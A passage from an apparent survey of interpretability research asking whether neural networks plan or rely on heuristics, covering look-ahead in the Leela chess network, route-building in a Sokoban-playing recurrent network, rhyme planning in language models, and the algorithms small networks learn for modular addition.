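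Pattern matching explains better than planning why the mechanisms differ so much between sacrifices and other tactics, and between mates and other wins. It also explains why the opponent's reply seems to matter so little, since a pattern can include the result of a forced capture without representing the capture. The probe's accuracy fits both explanations, because a network that recognises the whole tactic would also contain information about both moves. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

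Chess networks can also contain simpler rules. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites an ablation study of another network, Maia-3, in which one attention head has a distinctive role in suppressing "aimless" knight moves. Leela's look-ahead mechanisms seem to Jenner much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles, and he attributes much of Leela's strength to good decisions in ordinary positions.

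### Two lines of play at once

Even if Leela looks ahead, it may not compare alternatives. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network might follow one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, choose a move that is usually safe instead.

Cruz studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, A and B, where Leela gives each first move a probability of around 50%. Patching the landing square of the third move in line B often raised the probability of the first move in line A, and vice versa. The network therefore carries information about later moves in both lines, and this information affects its choice.

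This is evidence that the network looks ahead along two lines, but not that it has a mechanism for comparing them. The policy head converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If A and B have equal scores and the patch lowers B's by one point, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, although A's score hasn't changed. Two independent sets of heuristics, one for each line, would give the same result. L12H12 also appears to carry information within each line without mixing the two.

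The puzzles are also limited because their two lines are about equally good. To show that Leela picks the better line because of its consequences, a researcher would have to change how good one line's outcome appears and find that Leela becomes more likely to choose that line when its outcome appears better and less likely when it appears worse.

Look-ahead also affects Leela's evaluation of the position. Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions, this time measuring Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of its choice of move, and got broadly the same results. They expected this because the policy head and the value head share almost the whole network. The results show that the evaluation depends on future squares, but not that Leela evaluates several outcomes and chooses between them.

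### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues found positions where Leela plays the wrong move even though its look-ahead seems to work. They obtained a move from each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the policy head. In a tournament between layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,117 at layer 11 and 2,268 for the full network. More than half of this gain came after layer 11, around where L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's.

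The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" if an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. Using filters like those of the original study, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, along with 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison. They also required Leela to find the rest of the line after the correct first move. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. The correct line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are elementary mates in two.

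An intermediate layer could find the right move by luck. Middle layers tend to favour checks and captures, and 76.9% of the correct moves are checks, so a simple liking for checks would solve some puzzles without any look-ahead. The researchers therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Patching the third move's landing square | Large effect in middle to late layers, as in solved puzzles |
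| Zeroing the L12H12 entry that links the third move to the first | Log odds of the correct move fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Probing for the third move | Up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles |

The causal effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which the researchers attribute to the correct move's lower starting probability. They conclude that look-ahead operates normally. The average over the dataset supports this well, but the result for single puzzles is less clear. In some forgotten puzzles, patching indicated look-ahead and the layer before last still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the L12H12 link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, other routes or simpler preferences were enough to keep it there.

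The change usually happens very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the last layer's attention part, so the final feed-forward part must be what changes the answer. To find out what this part favours, the researchers used measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading chess engine. For each layer they calculated

preference for c = sum over legal moves of p(move) × (c after the move − c now),

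where c is one of these measures and p is the layer's probability for the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether this shift causes the errors. Using ordinary positions rather than puzzles, they calculated which direction in the activations increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They pushed layer 13's activations in the opposite direction. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

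The intervention is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't act only on forgotten solutions. With it, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive play would help even where the network had not worked anything out. That push may also account for some of the 71.7%.

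Forgotten puzzles also provide the clearest evidence that Leela doesn't always choose the move that leads to the best position by its own evaluation. When the researchers passed the resulting positions to the value head, it gave the correct move a better chance of winning than Leela's chosen move in 97.0% of cases. A planner that compared outcomes using this evaluation would have played the correct move almost every time. In these positions, the policy network instead seems to add up evidence from look-ahead and a learned preference for safety, with the preference outweighing the look-ahead. Combining inputs this way resembles a bag of heuristics, even if one of the inputs comes from looking ahead.

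### Learning a search engine's answers

To test whether Leela learned these errors from wrong answers in training, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. Leela's policy head learns to predict how often this search visits each move, and on average 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught Leela the solution, but they most likely never occurred in its training games. The researchers suggest that Leela instead applies a preference for safety that is usually sensible in ordinary games. Adding enough search during play corrects many of the errors.

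Like Leela, the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* was trained on a search program's results. These were evaluations from Stockfish, which relies heavily on search. The network plays without a search program, and Jenner and colleagues describe it as "arguably approaching grandmaster level". On tactical puzzles it is about as strong as the version of Leela in the look-ahead experiments, although the strongest Leela networks do better.

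The network's strength doesn't show how it finds its moves, and Jenner and colleagues mention internal look-ahead only as a possibility. Whether amortised planning counts as planning depends partly on the definition of planning.

Jenner and colleagues, citing Ruoss and others, report that a network plays worse when it picks a move directly from its policy head than when a program tries every legal move and picks the one whose resulting position the network rates highest. The program explicitly compares alternatives one move ahead, so it should add little if the policy network already made this comparison reliably within a single pass.

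Depth may be another limit. A second commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues noted that the gains in the Ruoss study seem to level off at around eight layers, and took this as a sign that ordinary networks have difficulty learning deeper look-ahead. He suggested reusing the same weights across layers, so that the network could apply one learned step repeatedly instead of relearning it in each layer.

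## Editing a stored plan in Sokoban and in verse

The second commenter proposed a chess network that applies the same learned step repeatedly. Such a network already exists for the puzzle game Sokoban, and researchers have gone further with it than with Leela. They have replaced a future move represented in the network with a different one and checked whether the moves leading up to it change to fit. Others have run similar experiments on language models that write rhyming verse.

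### A puzzle that punishes short-sighted moves

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The standard levels in these studies have an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can't move again, and a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can also block the only route for another box, so a move that earns an immediate reward may make the level impossible to solve.

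*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The usual version has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, arranged as a stack of 32 grids called channels. Learned filters, or kernels, update a square's numbers from those at that square and the eight around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each layer also receives a rough summary of the whole board. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, for a total of nine rounds of computation, and carries its activations over to the next move.

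During training, the network gets 10 points for solving a level, 1 for each box it places on a target, −1 for taking a box off a target and −0.1 for every step. It learns only from these rewards, with no built-in model of the game and, unlike Leela, no search results to imitate.

The network plays better if it gets more time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy and gave it "thinking steps", turns in which it sees the board but doesn't move. Six of these at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without the thinking steps, the network failed some levels that it solved with them, and in those levels it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

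The improvement from extra computation on the same board is a reason to look for a plan in the activations, but it doesn't show that there is one. Fixed rules that each apply only once wouldn't produce this improvement, but rules that run repeatedly and correct one another, as they appear to do across Othello-GPT's layers, could.

### Redirecting the player and the boxes

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers recorded whole games before training the probes.

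The simplest probes read only the 32 activations at one square and have 160 weights, too few to work out a route by themselves. They did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations at the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

Together, the probes' outputs form a map of arrows, which usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few steps of a level, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first follow a direct but blocked route, then switch to a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. However, these are selected examples, and they don't show what caused the map to change.

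To measure the effect of extra time, the researchers made the network wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. With each pass, the arrows tended to match the network's later moves better. The researchers also compared copies of the network saved during the first fifth of training. The more accurately probes could read a copy's plan, the more additional levels that copy solved when given extra time to think.

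To find out whether the network uses the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. The network normally takes the short one. They edited its activations in two places:

- On squares along the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" at every step.
- At the start of the long route, they added the direction that leads into it, until the player had moved (or pushed the box) that way.

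An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The researchers made 25 levels for the player's route and 25 for a box's route, and used each in eight rotations and reflections. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
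| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only the first step of the long route, and in their published examples the network then produced new arrows along the rest of it. This is good evidence that the network represents future actions and that these representations determine its moves. The box arrows also represent how the player's moves will affect the boxes, which is part of predicting consequences.

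The experiment provides less evidence about evaluation, because the edit marks the short route as one the network will never use, rather than making its outcome look worse. A defender of heuristics could reply that only one route then remains, and that simple rules for continuing along an open path would be enough to follow it. The results of the random controls for the player's route also varied greatly between directions, so the size of the advantage over them is uncertain.

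In a harder test, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used standard levels that greedy play can't solve and tried to change individual pushes at arbitrary points in a game. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the direction the probe read for a box, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box.

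Many of the failed edits would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall that it later had to leave. If the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. They suggest the network behaved this way because they edited only one square, while the activations at the other squares still contained the old route. A planner that checks consequences would behave the same way, but the researchers' explanation is simpler.

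The network also seems to have learned to give itself more time. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of such a circle, the plan read by the probe is less accurate than at the same point in other games (an F1 score of 51% compared with 68%), but it then improves faster. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the circles with thinking steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore appear to matter mainly because the network computes during them.

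Even so, the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a representation of a plan's value. The benefit of thinking time also didn't depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm would have to examine.

### How local rules build a route

In a second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the kernels themselves and found something closer to a choice between plans. They could read the plan without probes because 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Of the other 37 channels, 16 hold the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

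The researchers tested this division by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels changed the next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than editing through the earlier probe.

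Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two squares right to reach its target, with no walls in the way. Simplified, the network builds the route as follows:

1. One set of kernels detects boxes and targets and starts a route at each. "Box down" becomes active on the box's square, and "box right" becomes active on the square to the left of the target.
2. Another kernel copies "box down" to the next square down, because that is where the push would take the box. A backward version copies "box right" one square to the left, where the box would have to come from.
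3. A weaker kernel handles turns. It passes activation from "box down" to "box right" on the next square, so the two segments can join at the corner.
4. Walls and targets contribute negative activation, which stops the route from growing past them.
5. The route that goes right first and then down grows at the same time. "Box down" and "box right" are now both active on the box's square, and each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

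Each extension applies a local rule to a patch of nine squares. The rule would be a poor guide to the first push if it ran only once, but repeating it builds the route. The same few kernels extend routes in every part of every level. They also encode which square a box reaches after a given push, so Taufeeque and colleagues regard them as part of a learned transition model.

The same kernels can remove a route that fails. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target passed a junction and ended at a wall. Negative activation then spread from the wall back along the route and weakened it at the junction, where another direction took over and led to the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across similar cases from 512 levels, this edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for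 distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in channels for imminent ones.

This is the most complete evidence of planning in any network discussed so far, because all four parts are present in some form. The channels represent alternative routes, and the kernels predict where each push leads. Obstacles then count against a route, and the strongest remaining route determines the move. Cutting the connections through which two directions suppress each other left both routes active, which confirms that the network uses these connections to choose between routes.

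The evaluation is crude, however. Every step reduced the reward in training, but a route's activation doesn't decrease with its length. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. When the researchers started it with two partly built routes, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each two squares away from the target, it chose the longer one. A planner that compared the routes' lengths would have chosen the shorter one.

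Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues described. This is reasonable if connecting a box to a target counts as an objective represented within the network. A defender of the heuristics explanation can point to the network's crude evaluation, its preference for going straight, and its built-in bias towards some directions when routes are equally good, all of which are rules that are usually right but sometimes wrong.

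But each rule works on the results of the others, and the same procedure handles every level, so they don't make up a bag of heuristics as defined earlier. The kernels also work well outside their training conditions. The network learned on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer walls, and fails on long zigzag paths in larger ones. But after the researchers multiplied the strength of the extension kernels by 1.4 and used a probe to read its moves, it solved a 40-by-40 level. We wouldn't expect this if it had learned separate rules for familiar arrangements of boxes and walls. The researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they trained independently.

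### A rhyme word before the line begins

Researchers can look inside a language model for a planned rhyme word, much as they look for a planned route in a network that plays Sokoban. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before picking a last word that rhymed and made sense.

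To trace the computation, they built a more readable approximation of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Ideally, each feature is active for a single concept. They used this approximation to form hypotheses about which features influence which, then tested the hypotheses by changing the features' activations in the original model.

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyme sound activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line by promoting features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this wording to suit "habit".

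The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the corresponding word. For example, after a first line about the moon that ended in "light", the model had originally ended its line with "the peaceful night". With features for "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

The second version of the line leads naturally to its last word, so the edit changed the earlier words as well as the ending. This shows that the model represents possible future words and that these determine much of what it writes before them. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so if the model checks whether a planned word meets the poem's requirements, the inserted features overrode that check. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the model evaluates planned words, or that it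 compares the line ending in "rabbit" with the line ending in "habit" before choosing one.

The verse result may not show that the model predicts consequences either. A planner might consider writing "like a" and predict that "rabbit" could follow. The model could instead have learned which phrases often come before each word, so that an active "rabbit" feature raises the scores of phrases that often come before "rabbit". A defender of heuristics can accept that the model represents the target word in advance and explain the rest through such associations. On this view, the model has look-ahead, but it uses the future word like any other cue.

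It is also unclear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. More generally, they say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

### Preparing for later words and leaving useful traces

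A feature that helps with a later word may not be there for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later ones, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this also happens to be useful later.

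The breadcrumbs explanation of the couplet might be that the word "carrot" leads the model to represent rabbits, which helps it choose "His hunger" as the next words. By the end of the line, "rabbit" is already available and happens to rhyme.

Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations by changing how models are trained. In ordinary training, an error on a later token can also adjust the computation at earlier positions, because later positions use its results through attention. "Myopic" training blocks this, so the computation at each position is adjusted only to improve that position's own prediction. The difference in performance between the two kinds of model, the "myopia gap", measures how much ordinary models gain from preparing for later tokens, or "pre-caching". The results suggested little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but it became more important in larger models.

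The myopia gap is an average over large amounts of text, so it can't show which explanation is correct for one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues' edits can't either, because they show that Claude uses the information it has stored at the line break, but not why training led it to store that information.

In verse, the two explanations may also be hard to separate. People who write couplets often choose the middle of a line to suit its ending. A model that learns to predict their next word will therefore do better if it can guess the ending, so representing "rabbit" early helps it predict "like" as well as "rabbit". Training that rewards only next-word prediction could then produce a model that writes towards a rhyme. Even clear evidence of pre-caching wouldn't show planning in the demanding sense, because a model can prepare information for later without comparing alternatives.

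How far ahead models prepare seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the computation before the first output token reveals about later ones. In models trained on an artificial grammar, this computation mainly contained information about the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it also contained a lot about tokens much further ahead. This makes sense because the first step of a path can be wrong for reasons that appear only later, as in Sokoban. The measurement is correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use this information.

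### Smaller models and the same couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues tried to reproduce the couplet result in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, they require a planning feature to pass two tests. First, it must promote a particular future word. Second, suppressing it early must change the next token and at least one token in between, and must remove the future word from the output.

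Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no features passed both tests. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined. This is close to what the heuristics explanation predicts, and it shows that a sensible rhyming line isn't by itself evidence of planning.

The same model gave mixed results on simple programming tasks. In one task, it had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and never wrote the instruction. On other tasks, and even on other tokens of the same program, the model improvised instead of planning ahead.

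These tests may be too lenient for code. A feature counts as encoding a future token if that token is among the ten or so that the feature promotes most, and suppressing the feature only has to make that token disappear. A feature that helps the model recognise what kind of program to write might pass both tests without representing any particular token in advance. The evidence would be more convincing if inserting a different target led the model to write a program that fits it.

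In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran a test of this kind on couplets. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They say a model is planning only if it has a representation that causes it to write a particular future word and also to write a context that suits that word. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning.

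The largest of these models produced a correct rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified features for a different one. The model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. This result meets their definition of forward planning.

The edit also changed the words in the middle of the line, which would have satisfied part of Nainani and colleagues' second test. To check whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the edited one, then gave each to the model while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the new words had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have found a rhyming word more easily after the edited line. It did about equally well after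 both, so the new words led into the new rhyme no better than the original ones.

Their account of the normal process explains this result. In the larger models, features for the rhyme sound are active at the end of the first line but have little effect on how the model begins the second. Near the end of the second line, other features detect that the line is almost over and cause attention to retrieve the sound, and the model then picks a word that has it. In rare cases, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active early enough to set up a short phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen consider such features a possible early form of planning.

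Results from other studies are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families and 500 questions, each intended to have one of 20 nouns as its answer. It reports evidence of implicit planning across these models and describes circuits similar to those in Claude. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, in tests covering 444 rhyme pairs and 8,640 generated lines. The same edits did change the rhyme when made just before the model wrote it.

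The edits at the line break almost completely determined the next token, but their influence disappeared before the end of the line. The study therefore concludes that these models choose the rhyme only when they write it. Its results also weaken one of the arguments for planning in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found that their edits worked only at the line break, and took this as a sign that the model plans there. In the open models, edits also worked at only one position, but that position was the same for every direction the researchers added, including directions unrelated to the rhyme. An effect confined to one position is therefore not enough to show that a model plans there.

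Size may explain part of the disagreement. *Planning or Improvisation?* suggests that a threshold lies between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it takes to be at least a hundred times larger than the models it tested. This fits the results for Gemma and Qwen, but not the report of planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Alternatively, small models may store a plan in a form that the features in *Planning or Improvisation?* don't capture. Ma and Rui conclude that size isn't the only factor. In their experiments, whether a model develops a place where it makes causal use of the future rhyme also depends on its architecture, and strong representations of that rhyme aren't enough to produce one.

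### One word ahead

In the most convincing cases of planning in Qwen-3, the models look ahead a much shorter distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave them sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". To get the article right, a model has to anticipate the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

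In this model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither edit had much effect on sentences that required "a", which the models seem to write by default.

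To test whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the edits. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, including ones that promote the correct article. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single expression. That explanation is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which a model has to work out that one dog is left before choosing between "there is" and "there are".

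These experiments show that the model's representation of a later word can cause it to choose an earlier word that fits. They don't show the other parts of planning, because the model represents only one candidate noun and has no alternative to compare it with. A defender of the heuristics explanation could describe this as two associations, one from financial records to "accountant" and one from "accountant" to "an". The second association is useful with any description of an accountant, but it is still a narrow rule about one word.

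Hanna and Ameisen don't believe that the Qwen models have a general planning mechanism, even though some of the models' circuits meet the researchers' definition of planning. The circuits for articles and for couplets are different, and a model can have one without the other. The researchers describe these abilities as "piecemeal" and suggest that a model learns to plan for a particular task when this reduces its errors enough to be worth the capacity.

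The way language models learn may be part of the reason. During ordinary training, a model always continues from the correct previous words. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to deal with its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on the consequences of their own outputs may face more pressure to plan. The Sokoban network learned in this way, since a box it pushed into a corner stayed there for the rest of the level.

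## Whether heuristics and planning exclude each other

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined uses local rules to extend a route one square at a time, and comes close to planning in the demanding sense. If local rules can together produce a plan, finding heuristics in a network doesn't rule out a planner. Four arguments suggest that the contrast between heuristics and planning is badly drawn. They concern the level of description, parallel computation, the heuristics inside search programs, and methods that fit neither label.

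### Clock, Pizza and a list of remainders

Modular addition adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. It has become a standard test case for interpretability because small networks learn it perfectly. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that many studies have found that these networks arrange the numbers on a circle. Researchers disagree about what the networks do next.

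Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which mixes the two numbers in the same way every time. The researchers concluded that the two networks use different algorithms. An everyday clock face, with 30° between neighbouring hours, illustrates both:

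- Clock adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.
- Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint for 10 + 3 lies at 15° and the one for 5 + 8 at 195°, which are opposite ends of the line for 1.

Clock requires the network to multiply activations. Pizza requires only absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can compute easily. However, Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The two formulas for the score of a possible answer c show this:

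Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in Pizza is 0.71 for 5 + 8, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7.

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Each circle spaces the numbers differently, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The network therefore adds up several unreliable results that compensate for one another's errors, much as a bag of heuristics does, but each circle handles every pair of numbers.

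*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies that the remainders on division by 7 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and 7 × 13 = 91.

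Suppose a network must compute 58 + 43 modulo 91. It has one detector for each of the seven possible remainders on division by 7 and one for each of the thirteen on division by 13. Each detector gives one point to every answer with its remainder.

1. On division by 7, 58 leaves 2 and 43 leaves 1, so the sum leaves 3. The detector for 3 gives a point to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
2. On division by 13, 58 leaves 6 and 43 leaves 4, so the sum leaves 10. The detector for 10 gives a point to 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.
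3. Only 10 gets two points, and 10 is the correct answer because 58 + 43 = 101 = 91 + 10.

Twenty narrow detectors thus pick the correct one of 91 possible answers for each of the 8,281 pairs of numbers. A researcher who studied them one at a time would find a list of remainder rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. Removing the detector for remainder 3 would leave seven answers tied for each of the 1,183 pairs whose sum has that remainder, and would not affect the other pairs. The arithmetic ablations similarly did more damage on prompts that matched a rule. Here the detectors implement an exact algorithm, so selective damage isn't enough to show that a network uses a bag of heuristics.

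### How closely trained networks follow the theorem

Trained networks only approximate this scheme. McCracken and colleagues expected to find the exact version, but the networks often learned only one set of neurons that matched a factor of the modulus, alongside others that matched none. They describe each neuron as a wave, whose frequency is the number of full cycles it completes as a number runs through its range, here from 0 to 90. A wave with frequency 13 repeats every seven numbers, so it responds the same way to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7. A wave with frequency 8 repeats about every 11.4 numbers, so it can only group numbers that are roughly that far apart. The researchers call such a group an approximate coset.

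In their model of the whole network, the score of an answer k is a sum over the frequencies f that the network has learned:

score(k) = sum of cos(2πf(k − a − b)/91).

One of their trained networks relied mainly on frequencies 35, 25 and 8. Only 35 shares a factor with 91, so this network had a wave that repeats exactly every 13 numbers but none that repeats every seven. If all three frequencies count equally, the formula gives the correct answer to 58 + 43, which is 10, a score of 3. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 54 and 57, get 2.41. That margin is smaller than in the exact scheme, where the correct answer gets two points and no other answer gets more than one.

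This explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With one choice of safety margin, about 4.5 random frequencies give an even chance of clearly separating the right answer from all the others modulo 91, close to the number their networks learned. They also replaced neurons in many trained networks with fitted waves, usually without losing accuracy. Evidence for a bias towards exact remainders is mixed. Networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that match the factors of 66, but 100,000 networks trained modulo 91 showed no such bias.

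The unification is partly a matter of definition. McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets so broadly that, by their own account, any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about them. The theorem therefore can't show by itself that Clock and Pizza are alike. The informative findings are that the neurons are in fact wave-shaped and that a few frequencies suffice. McCracken and colleagues compare the two solutions to one search procedure written with two different data structures. On this view, Zhong and colleagues were right that the networks differ at one level, but the networks share an algorithm at a higher level.

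Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the lower-level difference as well, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole, including in the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both of those networks, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that Pizza predicts. They conclude that Clock as first described is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

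This conclusion covers only networks trained on modular addition, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-J uses Clock for ordinary sums. Zhong and colleagues also found that in the constant-attention network, the correct answer's score depends strongly on how far apart the two numbers are, while in the other published network it depends on this much less. Whether this difference makes them different algorithms depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, and interpretability has no agreed standard for that. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to any meaningful function.

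A claim that a network is a bag of heuristics should therefore specify the level it describes. Single neurons in these networks look like narrow rules, groups of neurons compute approximate remainders, and the whole network adds. But not every bag of heuristics can be accurately described as an algorithm at a higher level. In the door game, the bag of four rules picks a door with two coins when the other door hides three, so the simpler description "choose the door with more coins" would predict the wrong choice in that case.

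### Many checks from one short rule

A network that computes in parallel may look like a collection of unrelated checks even if one short rule generates them all. When adding two numbers, for example, a person works from right to left and carries a 1 when a column adds up to ten or more. A network with few layers can't go through a long number column by column, but it can check every possible source of a carry at once.

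In three-digit addition, the hundreds column receives a carry if at least one of these checks succeeds:

- The tens digits add up to 10 or more.
- The units digits add up to 10 or more, and the tens digits add up to 9 or more.

In 347 + 256, the units add up to 13 and the tens to 9, so the second check succeeds and the answer is 603. Three-digit addition needs six such checks in total, and ten-digit addition needs 55. The checks can all run at the same time, so longer numbers need more checks but no more steps.

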